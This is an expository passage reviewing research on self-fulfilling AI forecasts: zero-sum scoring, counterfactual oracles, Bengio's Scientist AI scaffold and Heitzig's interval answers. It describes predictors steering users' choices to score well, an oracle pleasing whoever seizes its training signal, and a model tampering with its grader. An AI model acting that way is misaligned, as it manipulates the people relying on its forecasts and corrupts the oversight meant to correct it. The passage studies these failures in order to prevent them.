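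The hospital acts on the most favourable forecast that either forecaster gives. If both claim that care leads to a 95% risk, the doctors withhold it and both forecasters score zero. If one of them switches to the true 20%, the doctors provide care, and she gains 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 while her rival loses the same amount. If both instead claim that the risk without care is only 10%, one of them can correct her figure to 90%. The doctors will still follow her rival's 10%, so she gains 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Since one forecaster gains by telling the truth in each case, neither pair of false forecasts is an equilibrium. Hudson's main theorem generalises this argument by showing that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every forecast for that option is honest.

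Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this for decision-makers in general. Engineers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

When options are vague, a prediction can again influence the outcome. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecast that she will not enjoy her meal may lead her to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. More precise options reduce this influence but make the list longer. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options require only about ten comparisons.

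The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and each takes the others' forecasts as given. As with the market, copies of one model might not satisfy the second assumption. Two copies that always changed their forecasts together would always score zero, whether they were honest or not. Forecasts for options nobody takes need not be exact, though a rival can exploit a very bad one.

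Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated user tended to pick the actions with the best predicted results. To make steering easy to learn, Hudson had the ordinary training method follow the full gradient, including each forecast's effect on the user's choice. With this method, forecasts became very accurate for the actions chosen, but average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, average accuracy and the user's results both kept improving, and the differences were statistically significant.

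One version of the zero-sum method trained the model against a frozen copy of itself. The copy makes the same forecasts, so the difference in score is zero whichever action the user takes, and the model gains nothing by influencing the choice. The resulting gradient is nearly the same as a stop-gradient. Another version randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. The two-forecast version removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the effect on the user's choice. Hudson suspects that small disagreements helped, because the more accurate forecaster gained if the user took the action the two disagreed about. The experiments used small networks in an artificial setting, and Hudson's proposed next step is to test the method on real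 data.

### Predictors that look alike in training

Many forecasting systems learn from historical records, which their own forecasts cannot have affected. Rubi and Johannes point out that such records cannot show how a system will behave once people respond to its forecasts. Suppose a model learns from old crowdfunding campaigns that had no forecasts, 30% of which succeeded. At least three kinds of predictor would fit these records equally well.

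| What the model has learned to do | Forecast on old records | Forecast once backers respond | True chance then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody reads it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Find a forecast that stays accurate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Find the forecast with the best score | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

All three have the same loss on every old campaign, so more records of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Which one the engineers get depends on how training happens to generalise. Rubi and Johannes would prefer the kind that ignores its own effects, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default. They are somewhat more hopeful that a model will treat each forecast separately and not use it to influence later ones.

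They also consider keeping a system from learning that it exists, so that it could not reason about its own effects. This would require removing that knowledge from the model, which is hard to do reliably, or censoring its training data. The censorship would have to be severe, because a capable system might infer its own existence just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

Unlike training on historical records, training on randomly hidden forecasts can correct a model that steers outcomes after deployment. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* stresses that any case may become a training case, and that the choice is made only after the system has answered. A model that cannot predict which cases will be chosen has to give the same kind of answer whether or not people will read it. If it forecast 0 to discourage backers, it would also forecast 0 in the hidden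 cases, where 30% of campaigns succeed, and training would correct it.

Even this guarantee has gaps, and the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists several. An oracle might predict that a hostile group will seize control of its training signal, and answer in the way that group will reward. The oracle might also have learned the wrong goal. Commenters on the post distinguish a model that tries to match the true outcome from one that tries to make the grading system record a low loss. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the grader. Engineers would have to inspect the models' internals to tell them apart before that happens.

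### The Scientist AI programme

Scientist AI, a programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most detailed current attempt to build such a predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its latest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want a system that can predict what agents will do, and what its own forecasts will cause, without choosing forecasts for their effects. They call it "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes occur.

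The predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements. Most of these record that a particular source made a claim, and the predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. The aim is for it to explain what people write without copying their goals. No part of training may reward a model for the consequences of using it. This rule also covers the choice among finished versions, so engineers may not keep whichever one scored best after deployment. That would rule out the selection that led the crowdfunding company to a site announcing certain failure.

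Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action. They require the predictor to answer questions of the form "how likely is this event if the system announces q?", so it estimates the response function. Records of earlier forecasts can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations. A predictor trained on each success rate together with the forecast that came before it could learn how success depends on the forecast, whereas ordinary retraining uses only the latest rate.

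A separate program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a fixed point of the estimated response function, which is a number that the predictor would still give after taking that number's publication into account. If there are several, the scaffold chooses by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would presumably mean publishing 0.1. The choice still affects the depositors, but the people who make it have to state their reasons. A score maximiser's preference for predictable outcomes, by contrast, is a side effect of its training.

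If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error. In the intensive care unit, this would be 70%, which is off by 20 points, while any forecast high enough to bring extra care is off by more than 50. The patient would again go without extra care. A safety check before publication compares the predicted risk of harm with the risk if no forecast is published, and withholds the forecast if the difference is too large. But if patients without a forecast also get no extra care, their risk is 90% either way, and the forecast passes the check. Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care would avoid this problem.

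Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by training loss and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others. The probability is at most that share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If the share were one in a billion and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training would not increase it much because nothing in the process rewards predictors for the consequences of their predictions. Both claims are argued from the design, not measured in a trained system, and part of the data-preparation method exists only as a list of requirements.

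The bound concerns harms that a single mistaken forecast is unlikely to cause. It does not cover the typical dangers of public forecasts, such as a bank run that one accurate forecast could start. It also leaves out harm from honest errors, deliberate misuse, and groups of predictors that affect one another. Preventing harm from self-fulfilling forecasts therefore depends heavily on the scaffold and on the people who write its criteria.

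### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes a rule for the scaffold that avoids having to choose among fixed points. The oracle reports a set of probabilities such that, whichever part of the set readers settle on and act on, the resulting probability still falls within the set. It reports the smallest such set that contains no superfluous values. A theorem about ordered collections guarantees that a smallest set exists even if the response function jumps. The set shrinks to the ordinary forecast when the public's response makes no difference.

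When the oracle has to answer with an interval, the interval is often easy to calculate. Suppose that higher forecasts never make the event less likely, and that reporting a range always leads to a chance between the lowest and highest that single forecasts within the range would produce. If the response is also continuous, the interval runs from the chance of the event without a forecast to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there. For the crowdfunding site, retraining from 0.3 gives 0.35, 0.375 and so on towards 0.4, so the oracle reports "30% to 40%". If backers read this as 30%, the true chance is 35%, and if they read it as 40%, the true chance is 40%, so the report is correct either way.

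Designers still have to choose a rule for how the predictor answers when several forecasts would be accurate, and that choice can affect the outcome. Heitzig imagines a start-up whose chance of success depends on what an oracle tells its founder and investors. Without a forecast the chance is 0.4, but forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be accurate. The smallest acceptable set lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and it leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because retraining from 0.4 leads downwards. Heitzig also defines a wider answer that includes all three accurate forecasts by covering the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Designers fix either rule in advance, so the oracle does not choose between forecasts. In Heitzig's model of how the founder reacts, however, the start-up has about a 22% chance of success with the narrower answer and about 41% with the wider one.
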